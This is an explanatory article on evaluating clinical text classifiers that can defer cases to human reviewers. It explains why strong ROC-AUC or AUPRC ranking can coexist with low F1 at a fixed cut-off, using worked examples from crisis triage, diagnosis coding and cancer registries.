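# Selective prediction and deferral to human review in clinical text classifiers: why ranking quality can exceed thresholded accuracy

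## From a clinical note to a decision: scores, cut-offs and abstention

A clinical text classifier is a program that assigns labels to medical writing, such as a discharge summary, a pathology report or a message from a patient. A label might be a diagnosis code, or simply "possible crisis". Most classifiers compute a score for each label, which rises with the evidence in the text, and count the case as positive if the score is at or above a cut-off (or threshold). In selective prediction, the program can also withhold its answer, usually when an error looks likely. In a hospital or registry, a person then normally decides the case. Whether this works depends on how well the scores rank the cases, which is different from how good the decisions are at any one cut-off.

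### One message, from text to action

Patients of Cerebral, an American online mental health care company, can write to their clinicians by chat, and some do so in a crisis. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes the system the company built to find those messages quickly.

Suppose a patient writes "I want to end it now". Every ten minutes, a script collects new messages and checks them against a list of 275 words and phrases common in crisis messages. If a message contains none of them, the system classifies it as non-crisis without scoring it. If this message contains at least one, a logistic regression adds up weights for its words and short phrases and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1, say 0.40. Because that is above the cut-off of 0.01, the system posts the message to a chat channel for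 crisis specialists, with a link to the patient's record. A specialist then reads it and marks the flag as appropriate or inappropriate. If the score were 0.004, the system would not post the message.

The team chose a very low cut-off, 0.01, based on how many false alarms people would read through to avoid missing one crisis. They put this question to six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists, who settled on 20 after discussion. That number was the group's judgement and can't be worked out from the wording of a message. The team then chose the cut-off with the lowest weighted total of errors, counting each missed crisis as 20 false alarms.

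In October 2022, patients sent 102,471 messages, of which about 0.55% were crises. The system caught 97.5% of the crises, and about two in three of the messages it flagged were crises. The median time from a patient's message to a specialist's response was between 8 and 13 minutes, depending on the day. Before the system was introduced, the average was over nine hours, according to the company's internal figures.

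### What a miss and a false alarm cost

A classifier can miss a true case (a false negative) or raise a false alarm (a false positive). The consequences of each error depend on the task. At Cerebral, a miss delays help for someone who may be suicidal, while a false alarm takes a little of a specialist's time.

Diagnosis coding attaches codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) to a hospital stay. The consequences of errors are largely financial, because many countries pay hospitals a fixed sum per admission that depends mainly on the codes. Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, treat a missed code as a risk of lost revenue and an extra code as a risk of problems at audit. They give the extra code half the weight of the missed one, and acknowledge that this is a modelling choice. Dowd (2025),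 in *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding*, points out that coding a condition the patient never had is fraud. An honest software error is not fraud, but the bill may at first look the same to an auditor. Nuzumlalı, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Label-Wise Attentive Temporal Convolutional Networks Improve Medical Coding* (a 2019 paper posted in 2026), consider the coder's time instead. They argue that striking out a wrong suggestion takes little time, whereas finding a code that the software missed can mean going back through all the documents.

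Cancer registries record every new cancer in a population, mostly from pathology reports. A missed report can leave a cancer out of the statistics, and a false alarm makes a registrar read a report unnecessarily. The British Columbia Cancer Registry tuned its rule-based software to miss fewer than 1% of reportable tumours. *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models* (2024), by Gondara, Simkin and colleagues, reports that registrars therefore read about 127,000 flagged reports a year and found about 38,000 of them to be false alarms. The registry requires an automatic system to catch 98% of reportable tumours, a figure based on the registrars' own accuracy. Since January 2024, it has used a pair of language models that meets this requirement.

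Registrars also abstract details such as histology and treatment from the records. This can take several hours per case, according to *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, and research-ready data can arrive up to three years late. Some cancers would be missed at any cut-off. In *Development and Application of Deep Learning Models for Case Finding*, Toh, Kongkamol and colleagues (2026) traced most missed cancers at a Thai referral hospital to patients whose original diagnostic report was in another hospital's files.

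Adverse drug event detection means searching notes and reports for harm that a medicine may have caused. A missed reaction stays out of the safety record. False alarms take up investigators' time, and enough of them can make a harmless drug look suspect.

### Counting the errors

A confusion matrix sorts cases by what the classifier did and what was true. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 messages at one cut-off.

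| | Crisis | Not a crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 910 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Prevalence, the share of cases that are truly positive, is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive: 40 of 80, or 0.50. Recall is the share of true positives that the classifier flagged: 40 of 50, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

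F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.62,

and it leans towards whichever is lower. The 910 correctly ignored messages play no part in it. They do dominate plain accuracy, which is 95% here, and a program that never flagged anything would also score 95%.

Precision is easy to measure in practice because someone reviews the flagged cases anyway. *Development and Evaluation of a Metadata-Driven Rule Repository and Daily Screening System* describes a Korean hospital's rule-based check on diagnosis codes. The check flagged 576 of 17,138 items, and coders confirmed 50 of them as errors, a precision of 8.7%. To measure recall, someone would also have to search the 16,562 unflagged items for errors.

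The meaning of a performance figure also depends on which cases it covers. Swaminathan and colleagues report a specificity (the share of non-crises left unflagged) of 97% for October 2022. If that figure covered all 102,471 messages, there would be about 3,000 false alarms and precision would be near 15%, far below the 66% they report. The two figures are consistent only if the specificity covers just the 9,795 messages that passed the keyword filter.

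With many labels there are many confusion matrices, so the results have to be combined. Macro-F1 computes F1 for each label and averages the scores. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions into one matrix and computes F1 from that. Suppose a common code has 90 correct flags, 10 false alarms and 10 misses (F1 0.90), and a rare one has 1 correct flag, 3 false alarms and 5 misses (F1 0.20). Macro-F1 is then 0.55 and micro-F1 is 0.87. *Code Like Humans* (2025), a paper on automated coding, explains that the many rare codes largely determine macro-F1 because it gives every label equal weight.

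Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 messages with a score of 0.30 are crises. Cerebral's team raised the share of crises in its training messages to 32%, and in live use the model overstated the risk for scores between 0.1 and 0.5. Such scores may still rank the messages correctly, but they are not probabilities, so a cut-off based only on how bad each kind of error is may be wrong.

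### Letting the model withhold its answer

So far, the program has had to answer every time. Letting it withhold an answer is an old idea. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) cites papers by Chow and by Hellman from 1970, and Chow's rule for when withholding an answer is better than risking an error dates from 1957. In the notation of Rabanser's *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a classifier f is paired with a selection function g. If g(x) is at or below a limit τ, the system returns the prediction f(x). Otherwise it returns the symbol ⊥, meaning no prediction. The confidence score determines which of these happens, although in Rabanser's general version a high g means doubt.

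Coverage is the share of cases the model decides itself, and selective risk is its error rate among those cases. Both leave out what happens to the rest. System error, the error rate over all cases, puts them back:

system error = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × reviewer's error rate on the withheld cases.

In the table above, the model makes 50 errors in 1,000 messages, an error rate of 5%. If it withholds the 200 messages with the lowest confidence, and 30 of the 50 errors are among them, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 20 in 800, or 2.5%. Selective risk stays at 2.5% however well the reviewer does, but the error rate of the whole system does not. If the reviewer gets 10 of the 200 wrong, the system makes 30 errors, an error rate of 3%. If the reviewer gets 30 wrong, the system makes 50 errors, and the clinic has paid for 200 reviews without reducing the total. If the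 reviewer gets 40 wrong, the error rate is 6%, higher than it was without review.

Review breaks even when the reviewer's error rate equals the model's own error rate on the withheld cases, here 15%. Even a careful reviewer may err that often, because the withheld cases tend to be the hard ones. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which human coders had error rates from 3% to 30%, depending on the complexity of the case. They also simulated review of 20% of hospital admissions, selected by estimated financial risk. Micro-F1 rose from 0.593 without review to 0.742 when the reviewers corrected every error, and to 0.698 when they missed 30% of the errors. Even the lower figure probably overstates the benefit, because the simulated reviewers never changed a correct code to a wrong one.

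### Abstaining, deferring and prioritising

A classifier abstains when it gives no prediction, and defers when it leaves the decision to a person or another system, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) tests deferral between models on tasks that include adverse drug event detection. BERT, a language model, hands some texts to another model, and a small logistic regression estimates when BERT is likely to be wrong.

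A system can also withhold part of an answer. In *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) send the most uncertain predictions to medical professionals. For diagnosis coding, they compare withholding all the codes for a note with withholding a single code. Coverage figures therefore need to specify notes or codes, because 90% coverage leaves reviewers with very different workloads in the two cases.

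Prioritising means that people read everything, and the scores only set the order. Cerebral's system did this even though it had a cut-off, because staff still went through the messages it did not post, as they had before. A crisis message that scored below 0.01 waited longer, but someone was still due to see it. If the company had used the scores to close low-scoring messages automatically, the same error could have meant that nobody read the message.

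Real systems mix these arrangements. *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* describes a system that sorts posts on the ReachOut.com forum into green, amber, red and crisis. It gives moderators a prioritised to-do list of unanswered posts from the top three levels. It leaves green posts to the forum's other users, so a green label is an automatic decision that no moderator is needed.

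### Good order, poor decisions

Prioritising cases needs only a good order, but automatic decisions also need a good cut-off. The usual measure of order is ROC-AUC, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is often reported with it. F1 can only be computed at a chosen cut-off, whereas ROC-AUC needs none, as *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026), a study of a clinical language model in use, notes.

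A model can rank cases very well and still make poor decisions once a cut-off is applied. Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman (2026), in *CoLa-ICD*, trained a model to assign 26,096 codes to discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. Its ROC-AUC, averaged over codes, was 0.977, close to the maximum of 1, but its micro-F1 was 0.600 and its macro-F1 only 0.108. About three quarters of the codes appeared ten times or fewer in the training data, which explains much of the gap between the two F1 figures but not why scores that rank cases so well lead to such poor decisions.

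Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on an earlier version of the database with 7,942 codes. Their best model had a ROC-AUC of 0.993 over the pooled decisions and a micro-F1 of 0.593. Macro-F1 can't be compared between the two studies because their code lists differ. Both teams tuned their cut-offs on validation data separate from the test cases, so a badly chosen cut-off probably doesn't explain the pattern. Distorted probabilities also seem an unlikely explanation, because the average calibration error of Chen and colleagues' models was below 0.01. However, an average over codes that are mostly absent can hide poor calibration on the rare ones.

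## What ROC-AUC and precision-recall curves measure

A single cut-off produces one confusion matrix. Lowering the cut-off step by step through a ranked list produces a series of them, and the ROC and precision-recall curves are two ways of plotting that series.

### Ten notes, two curves

Suppose a classifier scores ten notes for a possible adverse drug reaction, and a pharmacist who reads all ten finds a reaction in four. The table below lists these hypothetical notes from highest score to lowest. Each row gives the results when the cut-off equals that note's score, so the classifier flags that note and every note above it. The false positive rate is the share of notes without a reaction that the classifier flags, or 1 minus the specificity.

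| Score | Reaction? | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | no | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | yes | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | yes | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | no | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.45 | no | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0.20 | no | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | no | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
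| 0.05 | no | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate. It starts at the bottom left, where the classifier flags nothing, and moves up by 1/4 at each positive note and right by 1/6 at each negative one. Each step to the right adds a column of area under the curve, 1/6 wide and as tall as the recall at that point. The six columns have heights of 1/4, 3/4, 3/4, 1, 1 and 1, so the area is 4.75/6, or 0.79.

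Counting pairs gives the same number. Four positives and six negatives make 24 pairs. The positive note at 0.95 outscores all six negatives, the notes at 0.80 and 0.70 outscore five each, and the note at 0.30 outscores three. That is 19 pairs in the right order out of 24, again 0.79. The two methods must agree, because the height of each column is the share of positives that outscore that particular negative. In general,

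ROC-AUC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (positives × negatives).

*Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (Byrne, 2015) explains that the numerator of the empirical ROC-AUC is the Mann–Whitney statistic, which statisticians use to test whether one group tends to have larger values than another. If the scores carry no information, a random positive case outscores a random negative case half the time, so ROC-AUC is 0.5 at any prevalence.

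The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Average precision is the usual estimate of the area under the curve (AUPRC). Recall rises only when the cut-off reaches a positive note, so average precision is the mean of the precision values at those notes, which here is (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.75 + 0.57) / 4 = 0.75.

In the last row of the table, the classifier flags every note, so precision equals the prevalence, 0.40. If the scores were random, precision would stay near the prevalence at every level of recall, because the top part of a long list would contain about the same share of positives as the whole list. The chance level for AUPRC is therefore about equal to the prevalence. An AUPRC of 0.40 is no better than chance on this list, but it would be far above chance for a reaction that occurs in one note in 200.

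AUPRC also depends on the software used to compute it. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, ran ten tools on the same cell-classification data and got six different values, from 0.416 to 0.684. Most of the tools agreed on ROC-AUC. The tools differ in how they join the points of the precision-recall curve, which matters most when many cases share a score. Suppose the drug-reaction classifier had reported only "high" for the top five notes and "low" for the rest. Average precision would be 0.55, but a tool that starts the curve at a precision of 1 and joins the points with straight lines would give 0.725.

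### Same order, different decisions

Both areas depend only on the order of the scores. If every score in the table were divided by 100, the notes would stay in the same order, so ROC-AUC would remain 0.79 and average precision 0.75. With the original scores, the classifier flags five notes at a cut-off of 0.5, three of them correctly, for an F1 of 0.67, but after the division it would flag none at that cut-off. Any other change that preserves the order, such as squaring the scores, also leaves both areas unchanged.

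*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) makes this point with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing its probabilities by 100 would put even a woman at extremely high risk below the cut-off for advanced surgery, but it would not change the area under the ROC curve or the precision-recall curve.

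Such a rescaling would disrupt only a team that relies on a cut-off, and the team could not have foreseen the problem from a strong AUPRC. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall, so it does not reflect the chosen cut-off, although it may seem closer to a decision because it is built from precision and recall. Abstention requires a different ranking, with likely errors below likely correct answers, and neither ROC-AUC nor AUPRC measures that.

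### Does ROC-AUC flatter models when positives are rare?

Adding nine copies of each negative note to the list gives 60 negatives and 4 positives. Each positive still outscores the same share of the negatives, so ROC-AUC stays at 0.79. Average precision falls from 0.75 to 0.38. Precision at a cut-off of 0.5 falls from 0.60 to 0.13, so the pharmacist now reads 23 flagged notes to find three reactions.

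Many researchers conclude from this kind of arithmetic that ROC-AUC is the wrong measure for rare outcomes. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) ran a simulation with 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. The ROC plots were identical, but when a classifier found half the positives, its precision was about 75% with 1,000 negatives and about 25% with 10,000. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) also argues that ROC-AUC can be deceptive, because a large number of false positives is still a small fraction of a very large number of negatives.

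One minus ROC-AUC is the average share of negatives that score above a positive. Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.977 for their coding model. If a code with that value belonged to 10 summaries in 100,000, about 2,300 summaries without the code would on average rank above each summary with it, although a few badly placed positives could account for much of that average. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes ROC-AUC as favouring neither class but not reflecting the absolute number of errors.

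Ventura (2026), in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, argues that ROC-AUC alone is insufficient, using the records of 17,018 adults admitted to 41 Brazilian hospitals with COVID-19 between March 2020 and August 2022. One model predicted kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis, which 9.5% of the patients received. Another predicted death in hospital, which occurred in 18.0%. The models used structured data such as laboratory results rather than free text, but the measures work the same way for both. ROC-AUC was 0.928 for kidney replacement therapy and 0.945 for death, but at a cut-off of 0.5 the first model identified only 37% of the patients who received kidney replacement therapy. Ventura recommends adding precision, recall and macro-F1.

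The results for kidney therapy at three cut-offs point to a narrower conclusion.

| Cut-off | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.539 | 0.372 | 0.439 |
| 0.2 | 0.449 | 0.701 | 0.547 |
| 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.837 | 0.542 |

At a cut-off of 0.1, the model found 84% of the patients, and two in five of its flags were correct. ROC-AUC was 0.930 at the lower cut-offs. Changing the cut-off can't alter ROC-AUC, so the 0.928 at 0.5 probably comes from a separate training run. The model already ranked patients well at 0.5, and it missed patients there mostly because of where the cut-off was set.

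Ventura's team also tried rebalancing, or changing the training data so that the rare outcome is less rare. For deaths, one method narrowed the gap between the recall for survivors and the recall for deaths from 0.230 to 0.043, while ROC-AUC barely moved, from 0.945 to 0.941. The paper presents this as an improvement that ROC-AUC did not reflect. But lowering the original model's cut-off to 0.2 narrowed the gap further, to 0.016 (recalls of 0.896 and 0.880), without retraining. Another method reduced F1 for deaths from 0.721 to 0.345 and ROC-AUC from 0.945 to 0.809. Ventura calls the fall in ROC-AUC modest, but it means that the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 5.5% to 19.1%.

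The paper also misreads the precision-recall plot. It describes the curve for kidney therapy as close to random because the curve approaches the diagonal, but the diagonal is the chance line on a ROC plot. On this precision-recall plot, chance is a horizontal line at a precision of 0.095, and the model's precision at a recall of 0.70 was nearly five times that.

Macro-F1 can also overstate performance. In this study it is 0.695, the average of the F1 for patients who had the therapy (0.439) and the F1 for those who did not (0.951). The majority class is easy to classify, so it raises the average well above 0.439, the score that matters to a kidney specialist.

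Ventura is right that a hospital can't work out from a ROC-AUC above 0.9 how many patients it will miss, and that studies should report precision and recall at the cut-off they propose. But the numbers do not show that ROC-AUC measured the ranking wrongly. Saito and Rehmsmeier attributed the problem to readers making "an intuitive but wrong interpretation of specificity".

### Which ranking mistakes each area weights

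In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024), McDermott, Zhang and colleagues dispute the claim that AUPRC is better than AUROC for comparing models when positives are rare. They found 424 papers that make this claim, of which 167 cited nothing in support and another 135 cited only works that do not make it.

Their argument begins by writing the two areas in the same form. Take the score of each positive in turn as the cut-off t, and average over the positives:

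ROC-AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all cases scoring above t]

The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of false positives divided by the number of negative cases, which is fixed for a given dataset. Precision depends on false positives as a share of all cases scoring above the threshold t, and the number of those cases depends on the model. Near the top of the ranking, few cases score above t, so each false positive has a larger effect on precision.

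Among the ten notes, two positives rank directly below a negative. The positive at 0.80 is below the negative at 0.90, and the positive at 0.30 is below the negative at 0.45. Swapping either pair corrects one of the 24 comparisons, so ROC-AUC rises from 0.79 to 0.83. Swapping the upper pair raises average precision from 0.75 to 0.83, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.77. McDermott and colleagues prove that this difference between the metrics holds in general, at any prevalence.

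The better measure therefore depends on which mistakes matter to the user. If missing a case would do serious harm, the cut-off will be low, and even the lowest-scoring positives need to rise above it. AUPRC gives the least weight to ranking mistakes at these low scores. McDermott and colleagues recommend ROC-AUC here, although it weights all ranking mistakes equally rather than favouring the low-scoring ones. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are the more serious error and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when chemists choose a few molecules for expensive tests.

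Much clinical text work resembles the chemists' problem more than that advice suggests. If a safety team can read 50 reports a day out of 5,000, a swap at rank 3,000 doesn't change what the team reads, yet it affects ROC-AUC as much as a swap at rank 50. In Saito and Rehmsmeier's tests of gene-finding software, ROC-AUC and AUPRC ranked two tools in opposite order. On a dataset with 111 positives among 13,555 candidates, RNAmicro had the highest ROC-AUC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of 0.054, while MiRFinder had a ROC-AUC of 0.772 and an AUPRC of 0.106. Someone with the budget to check only a few candidates would probably prefer MiRFinder, but might not if they had to find nearly all the genes.

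The fairness objection applies even when only the top of the list matters. Suppose two clinics share a crisis classifier, and crises make up 5% of messages at one and 1% at the other. High scores will come mostly from the first clinic, so correcting ranking errors there will raise AUPRC more. McDermott and colleagues prove that if the model is perfectly calibrated for the low-prevalence group, then as that group's prevalence approaches zero, the single correction that raises AUPRC most is almost certainly within the other group.

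They also simulated groups with these two prevalences. In one experiment, they repeatedly shuffled the ranking slightly and kept whichever of 15 versions had the best overall score. Selecting by ROC-AUC improved the ranking within both groups, while selecting by AUPRC improved it in the high-prevalence group and made it worse in the low-prevalence group.

Evidence from real data is weaker. The team trained models on four public datasets, one of them hospital records, and compared groups by sex and race. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence. AUPRC favoured the higher-prevalence group more as the difference in prevalence grew (a rank correlation of 0.905), but that correlation comes from only eight comparisons, and the team calls the effect mild. Perfect calibration is also a strong assumption. Developers can still check for the risk easily by computing either area separately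 for each group.

### Proper measures and the case against F1

Ranking cases by their true probability of being positive gives the highest possible ROC-AUC and AUPRC. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) proves that ordering cases by their likelihood ratio (how much more probable the text is for a positive case than for a negative one) yields the lowest false positive rate, and so the highest precision, at every level of recall. Ordering by true probability produces the same ranking.

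This is close to what statisticians mean by a proper measure. A measure is proper if wrong probabilities can't score better on average than the correct ones. It is strictly proper if only the correct probabilities get the best average score, and semi-proper if some wrong ones can tie with them. ROC-AUC and AUPRC are semi-proper, because dividing every probability by 100 doesn't change either score.

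Ranking cases by their true probabilities does not always maximize expected ROC-AUC. Byrne constructs a case with four linked outcomes in which a forecaster who ranks them this way expects a ROC-AUC of 31/48, while one who moves the third outcome to the top expects 33/48. This happens because a positive that occurs alone is part of every pair, so ranking it correctly raises the score more. Byrne calls the example contrived and proves that this can't happen if the outcomes are independent or the number of positives is known in advance. Notes about the same patient are not independent, but the effect on a large test set is probably small.

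Van Calster and colleagues also require a second property, that a measure describe either statistical performance alone or the value of decisions. If it describes the value of decisions, it must properly account for the consequences of each kind of error. Of the 32 measures they assessed, 17 had both properties, 14 had one, and only F1 had neither. The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), reports the same counts.

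On this view there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", because it measures how well a model separates positives from negatives and was never meant to account for the consequences of errors. How rare a disease is in a population does not determine how serious it is to miss a case. The group therefore also accepts that no ROC-AUC value, however high, can establish that a model is useful. AUPRC fails the second requirement because it leaves out true negatives, which brings in an unstated judgement about how much different errors matter. The group adds that AUPRC has no clear interpretation. That seems too harsh, since average precision is the mean of the precision values a reader reaches at each true case while working down the ranking.

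To show what an improper measure does, the group simulated 2,000 datasets from a formula that gave the correct probabilities, and used a cut-off of 0.1. About 30% of people had the event. The correct probabilities gave an F1 of 0.500. A distorted version, which pushed probabilities below the prevalence towards 0 and the others towards 1, gave 0.563. ROC-AUC was 0.746 for both. The distortion raised F1 because it had the same effect as raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.3.

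The same thing happened with real patients when ADNEX was tested on 894 women. The model underestimated the risk of cancer, and the group corrected its probabilities. At a cut-off of 10%, the correction raised recall from 0.954 to 0.984 but lowered precision from 0.716 to 0.614. F1 fell from 0.818 to 0.756, so a team that judged the models by F1 would have kept the underestimated probabilities. Clinicians often use the 10% cut-off because they accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer treated. Net benefit applies that ratio by subtracting one-ninth of the false positives from the true positives. It was 0.443 before the correction and 0.444 after, so the corrected model was no worse by that standard.

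This is a strong argument against computing F1 at a cut-off chosen for clinical reasons. It is weaker when a team searches for the cut-off with the highest F1, as developers of coding software often do, because an order-preserving distortion then leaves the highest F1 unchanged. Van Calster and colleagues acknowledge this in a note. They also say that F1 is semi-proper when the cut-off equals the prevalence, but that looks like a near-coincidence of their simulation, since the cut-off that maximises F1 also depends on how well the model separates the cases.

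The objection that F1 ignores true negatives applies however the team chooses the cut-off. In the example of 1,000 messages with 50 crises, F1 was 0.62, but the same decisions have an F1 of 0.97 if "not a crisis" is treated as the positive label. Each correctly ignored message spares a specialist some work, so it is hard to justify leaving those messages out. In diagnosis coding, with 26,096 possible codes, almost every decision is a correct "no" to a code that nobody would have considered, so counting those decisions adds little. Van Calster and colleagues make no claim about tasks where true negatives are poorly defined, such as finding lesions in an image, and coding is similar to those tasks. F1 is easier to defend for coding, but at any given cut-off it still counts a missed code and an extra code equally, even when one error is more serious than the other.

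## Why F1 at a fixed cut-off can be low when ranking is strong

A classifier that ranks cases well can have a low F1 for two reasons. Its cut-off may be in the wrong place, and moving it would raise F1 without changing the model. The outcome may also be so rare that the tiny share of negatives ranked near the top still outnumbers the positives there, which keeps F1 low at every cut-off. Both reasons apply in most published examples, but a team can estimate how much each contributes before deciding whether to work on the cut-off or the model.

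### One ranking at three prevalences

Suppose a classifier gives each note an evidence value. Among notes without the condition, the values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among notes with the condition, the curve has the same width but a mean of 2.33. ROC-AUC is then Φ(2.33/√2) = 0.95, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Bayes' rule turns the evidence into a calibrated probability:

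odds = prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × exp(2.33 × evidence − 2.71)

probability = odds / (1 + odds)

In an example set of 100,000 notes with a prevalence of 1%, 1,000 notes have the condition. A note scores 0.5 or more if its evidence value is at least 3.14. At a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier flags 208 of the 1,000 positive notes and 84 of the 99,000 negative ones, so precision is 0.71, recall is 0.21 and F1 is 0.32. At a cut-off of 0.21, it flags 404 positives and 505 negatives. Precision drops to 0.44 but recall rises to 0.40, so F1 is 0.42, the highest value at any cut-off.

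The same calculation at two other prevalences gives these results, all with a ROC-AUC of 0.95:

| Prevalence | F1 at cut-off 0.5 | Best F1 | Cut-off for best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.39 |

At 20% prevalence, tuning the cut-off barely changes F1. At 1%, tuning raises F1 by 0.10, but the best F1 is still 0.35 lower than at 20%. The ranking and calibration are equally good in both rows, so that difference comes entirely from prevalence. A classifier of this kind would need a ROC-AUC of about 0.994 to reach an F1 of 0.77 at 1% prevalence.

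Real scores rarely follow two normal distributions. F1 for a rare outcome depends mostly on the few negatives with very high scores, and two classifiers with the same ROC-AUC can differ a lot in how many such negatives they produce. The table is therefore a guide to the expected F1, and a real classifier may do somewhat better or worse.

### Half the best F1

In each row of the table, the best cut-off is half the best F1. This holds for any set of calibrated probabilities, and the reason is easiest to see if F1 is written as

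F1 = 2 × true positives / (all positives + all flagged cases).

If a classifier flags notes one at a time from the top of its ranked list, a note with probability p adds 2p to the numerator of F1 on average and 1 to the denominator. The note therefore raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1, just as a new exam mark raises a student's average only if it is above that average. Probabilities decrease down the list, so F1 rises until the next note's probability is half the current F1, and after that it can only fall.

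Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove this result as a special case of a rule that also covers scores that are not probabilities. Among cases with a given score, take the ratio of positives to negatives. The classifier should flag that score if the ratio is at least

true positives / (true positives + false positives + false negatives),

counted at the best cut-off. In the 1% example this is 404 / (404 + 505 + 596), or 0.27. A ratio of 0.27 positives to each negative is a probability of 0.21, as in the table.

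F1 can't exceed 1, so the best cut-off can't exceed 0.5. *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) derives the same limit and shows that finding the best classifier for F1 would be no harder than finding the most accurate one if the right cut-off were known in advance. The paper also shows that this cut-off depends on the whole distribution of cases, so a team has to estimate it from data. If the aim is a high F1, the common default of 0.5 is usually too high for a calibrated classifier that makes mistakes.

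Because the cut-off that maximises expected F1 depends on the other cases in the batch, the same case can be flagged in one batch and not in another. Lipton and colleagues describe a case with a probability of 0.1. If every other case in the batch has a lower probability, flagging this one maximises expected F1. If the batch is large and all the others have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the cut-off is 1/3, so the case is not flagged. This rule is hard to defend to a patient, because whether their message is flagged or ignored would depend on who else wrote that day. A cut-off based on how serious each type of error is does not depend on the other cases.

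Moving the cut-off can compensate for distorted scores if they rank cases correctly. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that scores ranking cases by their true probabilities can reach the best possible F1 at some cut-off. The order of cases above the cut-off does not affect F1, because the classifier flags all of them.

Tuning the cut-off can't fix a ranking that is wrong near it. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) separates this problem from a badly chosen cut-off in an experiment on 100,000 artificial, highly imbalanced examples. The best possible F1 was 67.5%, because positives and negatives overlapped in the data. The best classifier before tuning was a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two classes, with extra weight on one kind of error. Tuning its cut-off raised its F1 from 58.0% to 67.5%. Logistic regression got no higher than 56.5%,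 because it could not reproduce the curved pattern of the true probabilities.

### Moving a misplaced cut-off

A clear example of a misplaced cut-off comes from breast imaging. In *Evaluating Federated Vision-Language and Vision-Only Models for Privacy-Aware Breast Cancer Imaging*, Wanniarachchi Kankanamge, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained five models to classify thermal images of the breast as normal or abnormal. One model had a ROC-AUC of 0.940, but its macro-F1 at a cut-off of 0.5 was only 0.385, slightly above the 0.354 obtained by calling every image normal. At that cut-off, it flagged every abnormal image but also 93% of the normal ones. With a cut-off chosen on separate validation data, its macro-F1 was 0.867.

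Almost half of the test images were abnormal, so a shortage of abnormal cases doesn't explain the low F1. The ranking is less impressive than it looks, because the test set had only 52 patients and the year an image was taken predicted the label with a ROC-AUC of 0.974. The model may have learned to recognise changes in how the clinic took its images. That weakens any medical claim, but F1 is calculated from the cut-off in the same way whatever the model learned.

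A chest X-ray prototype had the opposite problem. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy (2026), in *MIRROR*, trained a network for four passes over 7,200 low-resolution images and tested it on 12,000 others. For cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, ROC-AUC was 0.830, but the network did not label any image positive at a cut-off of 0.5. The same was true of 11 of the 14 findings. The paper concludes that the remedy is a separate cut-off for each finding, not a larger network.

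A better cut-off would only partly fix the low F1 for cardiomegaly, which appeared in 2.7% of the images. With a ROC-AUC of 0.83, the bell-curve model gives a best F1 of about 0.25. The detector never flags an image at the current cut-off, and it would still perform poorly at a better one. Any further improvement would have to come from the ranking.

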